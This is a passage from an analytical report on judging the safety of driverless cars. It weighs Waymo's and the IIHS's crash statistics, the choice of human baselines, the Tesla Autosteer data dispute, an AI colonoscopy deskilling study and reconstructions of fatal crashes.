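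Waymo also chooses which outcomes to display. According to its release notes, it refocused the page on the most severe ones in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Companies can make their results look better by picking outcomes after seeing the data, but severe crashes are the sensible choice for anyone interested in deaths, and the figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded.

Waymo does not yet report deaths as a separate outcome because its cars have not driven enough miles, but it says it will add them later. It has already published the human benchmark for fatal crashes, which limits its freedom to pick a favorable one afterwards.

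### The insurers' count

Waymo raises the human crash count to include unreported crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), instead leaves the police records of human crashes unchanged and counts only the automated cars' crashes that people would normally report.

The three researchers started with 1,692 reports filed under the order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that were not really crashes, or in which a person was driving the automated car, which left 736. Each researcher read the companies' written descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two had to agree, and the three discussed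 the remaining cases until two did.

The analysis included 80 crashes judged reportable and another 79 judged possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of those cars had no human driver. Over 49.96 million driverless miles, the 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The gap varied a good deal between cities.

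The reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%, based on 14 driverless car crashes. Another seven driverless car crashes had unknown severity. If all seven involved injuries, and none of the human crashes of unknown severity did, the reduction would be about 72%.

The result depended heavily on the researchers' judgments about which crashes were reportable. Counting all 372 crashes that the researchers sorted, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 7.4 times per million miles, 83% more than the police-reported human rate. Counting only the 25 definitely reportable crashes, their rate was 88% lower than the human rate. Neither extreme is a fair comparison, but the case for 68% rather than some other number depends entirely on how well three people sorted short descriptions of the crashes.

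Teoh and colleagues checked their sorting of crashes against signs of police involvement, such as an open police investigation. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But their figures seem to be slight evidence that it was too low. They rejected 577 crashes, by far the largest group, and 16% of that is about 92. Across all three groups, about 180 crashes had police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, using police involvement as the test would give about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a reduction of 59%, which is still large. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because officers can be involved in an incident without filing a crash report.

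Waymo's figure of 82% for injury crashes is close to the IIHS figure of 81%, which is reassuring because the two methods handle unreported crashes in opposite ways. But the figures are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's own mileage data and crash descriptions.

### Crash mix and empty cars

One way around the mileage problem is to compare the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash descriptions from every company that files under the order into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. It can show whether driverless cars crash differently from people, but not whether they crash more or less often.

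Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on the definition. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%.

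In the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that automated cars struck another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because each rear-end crash has one driver who strikes and one who is struck. Jang's method, called *quasi-induced exposure*, uses the number of times a car gets struck as a stand-in for how much it drives. If automated cars brake abruptly and so get hit more often, this measure will make them look better than it should. Teoh and colleagues' figures partly address this problem because they are based on mileage. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

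Jang also found a reason to be cautious about any study based on the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model identified it as such from the descriptions in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end comparison. The IIHS researchers presumably interpreted the descriptions better than the model did, but they relied on the same sort of text.

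Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash and affects any comparison of severity. Among the crashes that met Jang's severity threshold, 65.6% of the human ones involved an injury, against 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. For driverless cars with passengers the figure was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap. However, the occupied cars may also have driven different routes at different times from the empty ones, and Jang had data on only 80 crashes of occupied cars.

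The 42% applies to how severe crashes are once they happen, not to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars contribute to that reduction. Of the 33 occupied Waymos in their sample, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If the rate for empty cars had matched the rate for occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the 81% reduction would have been about 74%.

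Empty cars account for a small part of the difference in injury crashes. Waymo argues that airbags provide a check, because they deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument, and it agrees with the rough estimate.

Whether counting empty miles biases the comparison depends on what travel the driverless cars replace. A human taxi driver cruising between fares is at risk, and a driverless car removes that person from danger, which is a real benefit. But someone who would otherwise have driven their own car would not have made the empty trip. If, hypothetically, 40% of Waymo's miles were empty and none of them replaced human driving, the expected number of human injury crashes would be 614 instead of 1,024, and the estimated reduction would be 70%. Teoh and colleagues note that mileage split by whether anyone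 is riding is unavailable for both Waymo and human drivers, so nobody outside the company can replace the hypothetical 40% with a real figure.

### Fleets without published mileage

Of the 159 crashes in the IIHS count, 50 involved Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi business, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Another 10 involved Amazon's Zoox, and 10 involved other companies. Without mileage, we can learn almost nothing about safety from these counts. Zoox's crash rate would be about two and a half times the human rate if its ten crashes happened over 1 million miles, but 75% below the human rate if they happened over 10 million. Some of Zoox's cars also had a human supervisor, so a useful figure would have to separate supervised miles from driverless ones.

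Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised operation reported separately. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a programme for comparing technologies. NHTSA can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation, which may be enough for finding faulty cars, but the public is left unable to calculate crash rates.

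The reports have other problems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies must file before they have verified the facts, and that those with better sensors and data links learn of more crashes. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their written descriptions confidential. Researchers can miss driverless crashes because companies label them differently. Waymo enters "none" under driver type for its driverless cars, whereas Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that filtering for "none" therefore returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

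Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the underlying problem extends to other deployed AI systems. Incident reports can serve their original purpose well and still be unsuitable for comparing systems, because a system with more users has more chances to fail. They also point out that the operator has the best information on exposure but also an interest in the result. Publishing the mileage and methods, as Waymo does, reduces this problem, and outside replication reduces it further.

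NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could add mileage reporting when it does. The need for mileage data will grow because the IIHS method does not scale. Three people read 977 descriptions, but NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems.

### From injuries to deaths

If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, they also cause 82% fewer deaths only when the injury crashes they avoid are, on average, as deadly as the ones they still have. The two reductions can differ if the fleet is better or worse at avoiding deadlier types of crash than other types, or if crashes of the same type become more or less deadly.

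Deaths can fall by a smaller share than serious injuries when the mix of crashes changes. In the invented fleet, serious injuries fell by 80%, but deaths fell only from 12 to 5. This could happen if 2 in 100 serious side-on crashes were fatal, compared with 42 in 100 serious head-on crashes, and side-on crashes fell by a larger share than head-on ones.

| | Side-on crashes | Head-on crashes | All serious crashes | Deaths |
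|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 180 | 20 | 200 | 12 |
| Fleet | 30 | 10 | 40 | about 5 |

The fleet is very good at avoiding the common type and only fairly good at avoiding the deadly one.

Waymo's actual reductions do differ by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
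| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Following on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In the IIHS sample of such crashes between two vehicles, the other driver hit the Waymo in 13 of 15. These crashes often cause neck pain on city streets but seldom kill, so their larger share probably makes Waymo's remaining crashes less deadly than those of human drivers. Serious injuries also fell by more than injuries overall, and a simple extrapolation suggests that deaths would fall by at least as much as injuries.

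A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, 27% of fatal crashes happen at intersections. Intersection collisions between vehicles make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, so Waymo's best category counts for less when crashes are weighted by deaths. Waymo's intersection collisions fell by 96% and its other injury crashes by 73%. Weighting these reductions by 27% and 73% gives a 79% reduction in deaths, slightly below 82%. This assumes that crashes outside intersections are otherwise alike, which they are not.

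Head-on collisions, which are among the deadliest crashes, are the clearest reason for doubt. Waymo's cars had 9 in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected with human drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Teoh and colleagues counted five reportable head-on crashes across all companies, and the automated car was not the main contributor in any of them. Even a carefully driven car may be unable to avoid a vehicle that crosses the centre line.

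Crashes of a given type could also become more or less deadly. Waymo says that it designed its cars to reduce or eliminate the main causes of fatal crashes, which it lists as speeding, impaired driving, distraction and people not wearing seat belts. The claim is convincing for the first three, since software replaces the human driver, but passengers still decide whether to wear seat belts. Of the 33 occupied Waymos in the IIHS sample, 5 had at least one unbelted person.

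Waymo has classified three crashes as causing serious injury or worse, so at most three of its classified crashes were fatal. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so zero to three fatal crashes would be a reduction of 50% to 100%. But human drivers who average six would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so three fatal crashes would not be convincing evidence of a saving.

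Six expected fatal crashes is probably too many for the streets that Waymo uses. Analysts caution that its cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), while Teoh and colleagues' human crash data cover whole metropolitan areas, including fast main roads. About a fifth of the human crashes happened where the speed limit was above 45 miles an hour, and none of Waymo's did. If the expected number were three, three fatal crashes would mean no improvement on human drivers, and even zero would only just rule out the human rate at the 5% level.

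## Which human standard the system is compared with

Crash studies so far have compared Waymo's cars with all drivers on nearby surface streets, including drunk drivers and people in older cars. Researchers could instead use sober and attentive drivers, ride-hail drivers, or people in the newest cars. For estimating net lives saved, the right baseline is whatever the riders would otherwise have done. The other baselines are useful for other questions, but most of them have much less data available.

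### Four baselines for driving

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers because it wants to measure its effect on the "status quo", the same standard researchers used to judge electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking. Governments publish this group's crashes and mileage by city. The average driver is the right comparison if Waymo's rides replace a typical mix of driving, but it is too lenient if riders would otherwise have had a better driver than average.

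Many people would expect a driverless car to do better than the average of all drivers, including drunk ones. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, accept in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that it should do at least as well as an unimpaired driver. A crash rate for unimpaired drivers is hard to calculate because, although police often record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

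The death rate for sober driving changes little whether drunk drivers cover 1% or 5% of the miles. Roughly 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover 1% of the miles, the death rate over the remaining miles is 0.70/0.99, or 71% of the overall rate. If they cover 5%, it is 74%. In both cases, the 12 deaths expected in the invented fleet example fall to between 8 and 9. This baseline is slightly too strict because it also removes the sober people whom drunk drivers killed, and a driverless car still shares the road with drunk drivers.

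Distraction is harder to handle, since the same person can be watching the road one second and a phone the next. Scanlon and colleagues describe a method that Noah Goodall used to estimate the crash rate of a "model driver", someone sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Goodall used naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, to estimate how much less often people crash in that state, then scaled down the overall crash rate to match. Volunteers have few serious crashes, so the method is probably weakest for deaths. Waymo also simulates an attentive driver's response to individual crashes, but that does not give a crash rate per mile.

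Ride-hail drivers may be the closest counterfactual, since Waymo calls its service comparable to human ride-hailing. But Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for these drivers across a wide range of crash severities. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found Waymo's rate below the human ride-hail benchmark and Cruise's well above it. Estimates of the human rate varied, however. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers, but less often than ride-hail drivers did according to two university estimates.

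A ride-hail baseline also changes the number of people at risk. Koopman told the transport writer David Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of their California mileage (Zipper 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). A robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half has 0.5 people in it on average, whereas a taxi doing the same work has 1.5, including the driver. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants as in ordinary taxis. This reduction is real only if the rider would otherwise have taken a taxi rather than driven alone.

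The last baseline, people driving the newest cars, shows how much of the benefit buyers could get just by replacing old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made this comparison directly. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) counted liability claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible for a crash, over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo reported the following results.

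| Human baseline | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured cars | 88% | 92% |
| Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

Working backwards, the newest cars had about 14% fewer property claims and roughly 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. This difference hardly affects the comparison with Waymo, whose claims are about a tenth of the human level, but it would matter much more for a fleet with a smaller lead. If using newer cars as the standard cut the 12 expected deaths by 20%, the invented fleet's net saving would fall from 7 lives to 4.6.

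With insurance data, researchers don't have to decide which crashes people would have reported to the police. But the data measure liability, so a Waymo passenger hurt by someone else's mistake would not appear in Waymo's count. Several of the study's authors worked at Waymo, and the insurer's data on human drivers are not public in the way police records are.

### Why San Francisco gives both 35% and 90%

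The IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes on average over four cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that is based on two crashes. On its own page, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest reduction in any city.

Much of the gap exists because the two figures count different crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo had five injury crashes over 16 million miles in San Francisco, or 0.31 per million miles, which is 76% lower than the 1.28 for human drivers. With only five crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 43% to 92%, which includes Waymo's 90%.

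In the remaining crashes, nobody was known to be hurt. Waymo's cars had 1.25 of these per million miles, slightly more than the 1.12 for human drivers. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that the 35% may reflect inconsistency in what gets reported to the police. The human data support this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crashes in police records involved an injury, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. It seems likelier that many minor crashes around San Francisco never enter the records than that drivers there are unusually good at avoiding them. Arizona's lower reporting threshold could explain Phoenix's smaller share, but Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco. If San Francisco drivers had as many crashes without injury per mile as Los Angeles drivers, the 35% would become 56%.

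The remaining difference, between 76% and 90% for injuries, comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo counts more of its own injury crashes than the IIHS researchers did, 0.67 per million miles instead of 0.31. But its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times theirs. Part of that gap comes from a correction for crashes that people don't report to the police. Multiplying Waymo's benchmarks by 0.68, as in the table, removes this correction.

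| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Waymo's benchmark without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 4.56 |

The Waymo and IIHS human rates agree to within 4% for Phoenix and Los Angeles. For San Francisco, Waymo's is 3.6 times the IIHS rate, probably because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars kept roughly to San Francisco itself during the study. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found that weighting Waymo's county benchmark by where its cars drive raises it by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity. Removing even a 47% increase would leave Waymo's human rate 2.4 times the IIHS one. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from comparing a dense city with an area that includes its suburbs,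 though neither study measures that separately.

Two smaller causes are less clear. The official estimate of human mileage in the San Francisco area jumped by 29% in 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Using the 2023 mileage for 2024 would raise the 35% figure to 41%. The periods also differ. The IIHS data stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo has since driven about four times as many miles in the Bay Area as it had by then. It is unclear how much its performance changed over that time.

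The choice of human baseline changes how much safer Waymo appears. Waymo's latest San Francisco injury rate is 64% below the IIHS human rate and 90% below Waymo's own benchmark, with the same correction for unreported crashes applied to both human rates. Waymo's benchmark is better for estimating what would have happened if humans had driven its trips, because it is weighted toward the streets where those trips took place. Waymo did the weighting itself, but it publishes its mileage by small map area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

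The right benchmark can also change within one city. Scanlon and colleagues report that during early testing in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the benchmark for their streets was more than 30% above the average. A fixed citywide figure would have made the cars look too good at first and too bad later.

Time of day could also matter. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, a benchmark averaged over all hours understates their advantage, because human crash risk is higher at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, add a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks by hour and day.

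Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that Waymo's comparison was not "apples to apples" because its cars had mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. He also wanted controlled experiments and an unbiased analysis. Waymo replied by pointing to its published data. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, partly provides the independent analysis Liu wanted, and both it and Waymo exclude freeways from the human figures. But his point about speed still applies to the IIHS benchmark, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes.

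### Comparisons with the wrong drivers

For years Tesla published how many miles its cars drove per crash while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, next to the figure for all American vehicles. In the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, compared with one per 702,000 miles nationally. But people use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average American car. Drivers are also supposed to watch the road the whole time Autopilot is on.

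Road type alone can make a system look much safer than human drivers. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human crashes were on freeways. If freeways carried 40% of the miles, the freeway crash rate would be 0.22/0.40, or 55% of the average for all roads. A system that drove only on freeways, exactly as well as humans do there, would then appear to crash 45% less than that average.

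The dispute over Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, shows how missing data can bias a comparison even when the baseline is better. NHTSA compared the same Teslas before and after they received the software, which removes most differences between cars and drivers. When it closed a defect investigation in January 2017, it reported that crashes with an airbag deployment had fallen almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Quality Control Systems, a small research company, sued to get the data and published its own analysis in 2019. Most of the 43,781 cars had gaps in their mileage records around the time of installation. The calculation left out the missing miles but counted the crashes that happened on them, which inflated the crash rate before Autosteer.

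Only 5,714 cars, 13% of the total, had complete records, and their crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. These cars may not have been typical, so this is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, but it does undermine the 40% figure. NHTSA's comparison also took into account only whether a car had Autosteer, not whether the driver had it switched on. The agency had already said in 2018 that its investigation did not assess how effective Autosteer was.

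Critics of driverless cars can use the wrong baseline too. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, although they were not directly responsible for either. Waymo looks worse than human drivers if that record is set against the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, but this compares vehicles in fatal crashes with deaths, a mismatch that Scanlon and colleagues warn against. At the IIHS rate of about 22 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.8 over the same distance. They would have two or fewer nearly half the time, so the corrected comparison is not evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Raifman agrees that the mileage is too low for a clear conclusion.

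### Which trips the cars replace

Even a perfect per-mile comparison cannot show how many people will die in total, because driverless cars may change how much people travel. Koopman told Zipper, "Civilized countries look at car deaths per capita instead of car deaths per mile."

Zipper gives an example in which driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers but total driving grows by 30%. Crashes then rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. In general, if a fleet's crash rate is a fraction f of the human rate, the fleet reduces crashes only if more than f of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. In Zipper's example f is 80%, but only 1/1.3, or 77%, of the miles replace human driving.

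For Waymo's injury crashes, f is 18%, so travel would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. If half the miles are empty and would not otherwise have been driven, more than 36% of the passenger miles must replace human driving for a net benefit. A service whose main competitors are Uber and Lyft probably meets that threshold.

The result could be different for deaths, because nobody yet knows f for them. In the invented fleet, with 5 deaths instead of the 12 expected from human drivers, f is 42%. If half of that fleet's miles were empty, 83% of its passenger miles would have to replace human driving for it to break even, and a modest shift of riders from buses could make it cause more deaths than it prevents.

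A rider who switches from a bus to a robotaxi usually takes no human-driven miles off the road, because the bus would run anyway. That rider also leaves one of the safest ways to travel. People on foot are at greater risk per mile than people in cars, so someone who takes a robotaxi instead of walking may be safer on that trip. But the trip adds a car to the street, which is a risk to everyone still walking, and the rider loses the exercise, which crash statistics would not show.

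Waymo cites studies suggesting that shared driverless cars could greatly reduce total mileage, but a fleet that drives empty half the time is unlikely to be doing so yet. Independent researchers have little data to check this. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA), notes that Waymo stopped publicly disclosing local trip numbers in 2025. Even with those numbers, researchers would have to ask riders how they would otherwise have travelled.

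### Baselines that move

A human baseline applies only to the period it describes. Scanlon and colleagues give the American traffic death rate as 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024. A fleet with a rate of 1.0 would be 70% below the 1976 rate but only 17% below the 2024 rate. The fleet's estimated advantage will therefore shrink as human driving gets safer, even if its own death rate stays the same.

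Some of that future improvement will come from automation in ordinary cars. Waymo says that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. That would cut crashes overall by about one eighth, close to the 14% reduction in property claims for the newest cars. The relevant alternative to a driverless car is increasingly a person driving a car that can brake by itself.

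Waymo's system also includes people, because remote staff can respond when a car requests help in an unusual situation. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has argued that a safety claim is incomplete without information on this "human babysitting". Waymo replied that TÜV SÜD, a German safety company, had audited its remote assistance programme and found that it met industry standards, but an audit of that kind does not show how often the staff step in. The crash figures are still valid for the cars and staff together, but they would not necessarily hold for a much larger fleet with fewer staff per car. Many Waymos stopped in San Francisco intersections during a power cut in December 2025, and Cummings has suggested that the remote staff may have played a part.

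In medicine, the system can change the baseline it is compared with, because doctors who use AI may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The outcome, a surrogate for deaths from bowel cancer, was how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without the software.

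The fall of 6 percentage points is probably not due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5, but it may have a cause other than loss of skill. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have been less careful. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that the doctors had practised for years.

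Whatever its cause, the fall changes how useful the software appears. With its help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is 2.9 percentage points better than the same doctors working without it in the same period, but 3.1 points worse than the doctors before the software arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. But if doctors did lose skill, and a hospital tested the software by switching it off for some patients, part of the measured benefit would only make up for that loss.

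## What single accidents and their reconstructions show

A human baseline averages over many drivers, so it cannot show what would have happened in a particular crash with a different driver. Investigators can try to find out by reconstructing the crash on a computer and rerunning it with a different driver in one of the vehicles.

If a crash involved only human drivers, simulating it with a driverless car's software in place of one of them helps to estimate the deaths that the software prevents. If it involved a driverless car, simulating it with a model of a human driver in place of the software helps to show whether the software caused the harm. In the invented fleet example, these simulations would help to separate the 9 deaths prevented from the 2 caused, which crash rates alone could not do. But each comparison is between a real outcome and a simulated one, so the answer depends on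 the simulator.

### Software in place of a human driver

The best-known study of this kind is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, all from Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs taxis. They had 72 crashes left after dropping cases without enough documents or a usable map, roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and vehicles unlike their own, such as motorcycles.

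An outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs and other records to reconstruct how each vehicle moved before the impact. The firm did not know that Waymo was the client or the purpose of the work. Waymo's researchers then labelled the road user who made the first unexpected move, for example by running a red light, as the *initiator*, and the one who had to react as the *responder*. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software.

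A car that keeps to the speed limit reaches a junction later than a speeding one, and could avoid the crash for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Driver replaced by the software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | No change |
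|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the four less severe ones, a vehicle turned left across its path.

The perfect score as initiator is mostly to be expected. The human initiators had run red lights, turned without a safe gap or drifted out of their lanes, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids such crashes almost by design. The result confirms that the software would not repeat the errors that killed people in Chandler. But it can't reveal new kinds of error, because the records contain only crashes that human drivers had. So the method can estimate the 9 deaths prevented but not the 2 caused.

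The 82% is more informative, since the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. With only 39 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 92%. The figure also depends on what the simulations left out. The simulated other party carried on without braking or swerving, which Scanlon and colleagues reasonably call conservative, because real people often try to avoid a crash. But the simulations mostly omitted surrounding traffic, because police records seldom describe it. If a van hid the danger from the original driver, it would usually be missing from the simulation and so would not hide the danger from the software.

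A reconstruction that lets the other party react relies on a guess about human behaviour. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what would have happened if Waymo's safety drivers had not taken over. The researchers first replayed everyone else's recorded movements, but a following car could then drive straight through the simulated Waymo, so they had to model how the following driver would have responded.

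Waymo also built the simulator. Its researchers checked the simulated sensors against recordings from real cars, but the Chandler paper names no outside body that validated the system. The simulated sensors perform as real ones do on average, and some crashes were avoided so narrowly that slightly worse perception could have changed the outcome.

### An attentive human in place of the software

Some of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were probably drunk or distracted, so doing better than them is a modest achievement. Waymo also uses a tougher standard called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It models a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, though no real person drives this way all the time. The model's reaction times come from recordings of people avoiding real collisions, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*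 (2022). Once it reacts, it brakes progressively harder up to a maximum and can also swerve, as *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains.

Waymo's researchers put the software and the model in the responder's place in 16 of the Chandler conflicts (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). The software avoided 12 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model avoided 10 and cut the risk by 84%. The software therefore left less than half as much risk, though a difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over the original drivers came from paying attention.

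Waymo again used a model of an attentive driver after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The company wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road from in front of it, and she had minor injuries. The NTSB confirms the initial speed but gives no speed at impact, so the 6 and 14 are Waymo's figures.

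The gap between impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph would result from a human braking about a quarter of a second later than the software, which is plausible. But the modelled human was apparently already doing 17 mph when the girl appeared, and critics object that a careful driver would have been going more slowly. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the test should be how a careful and competent driver would have reacted to the risk around the school. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

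The car's starting speed matters a great deal. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers, so a car that slows from 17 miles an hour to 6 could have stopped completely in the same distance from 15.9. The girl was about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. If the Waymo had still been doing 15 when she appeared the same distance ahead, it would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's modelled human driver would have stopped in time from a starting speed of about 14, assuming hard braking and a reaction time of around a second.

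Waymo's car was within the 25 mph limit where the crash happened. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) suggests that it had probably been speeding moments earlier, in the 15 mph zone. The NTSB has not said so, and gentle acceleration after the end of the zone would also explain its speed of 17 mph. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the broader question of whether the car had used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

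Waymo's own research supports the critics' emphasis on caution. In 20 of the 32 Chandler crashes that its software avoided as the responding driver, it adjusted early enough that it never had to brake hard or swerve. An attentive-driver model that takes over at 17 miles an hour leaves out any such early adjustment by the human. Waymo's software probably reacted better than an attentive human would have at the same speed, but this doesn't show that a careful human would have hit the girl.

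### Sorting crashes by fault

A simpler method is to read many crash reports and ask who made the mistake. The newsletter Understanding AI did this twice for Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* covered 45 crashes from February to August 2025. Other drivers were mostly or wholly responsible for 37, and four were ambiguous. The remaining four involved no driving mistake. In three of these, a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter, and in the other, a wheel fell off the Waymo.

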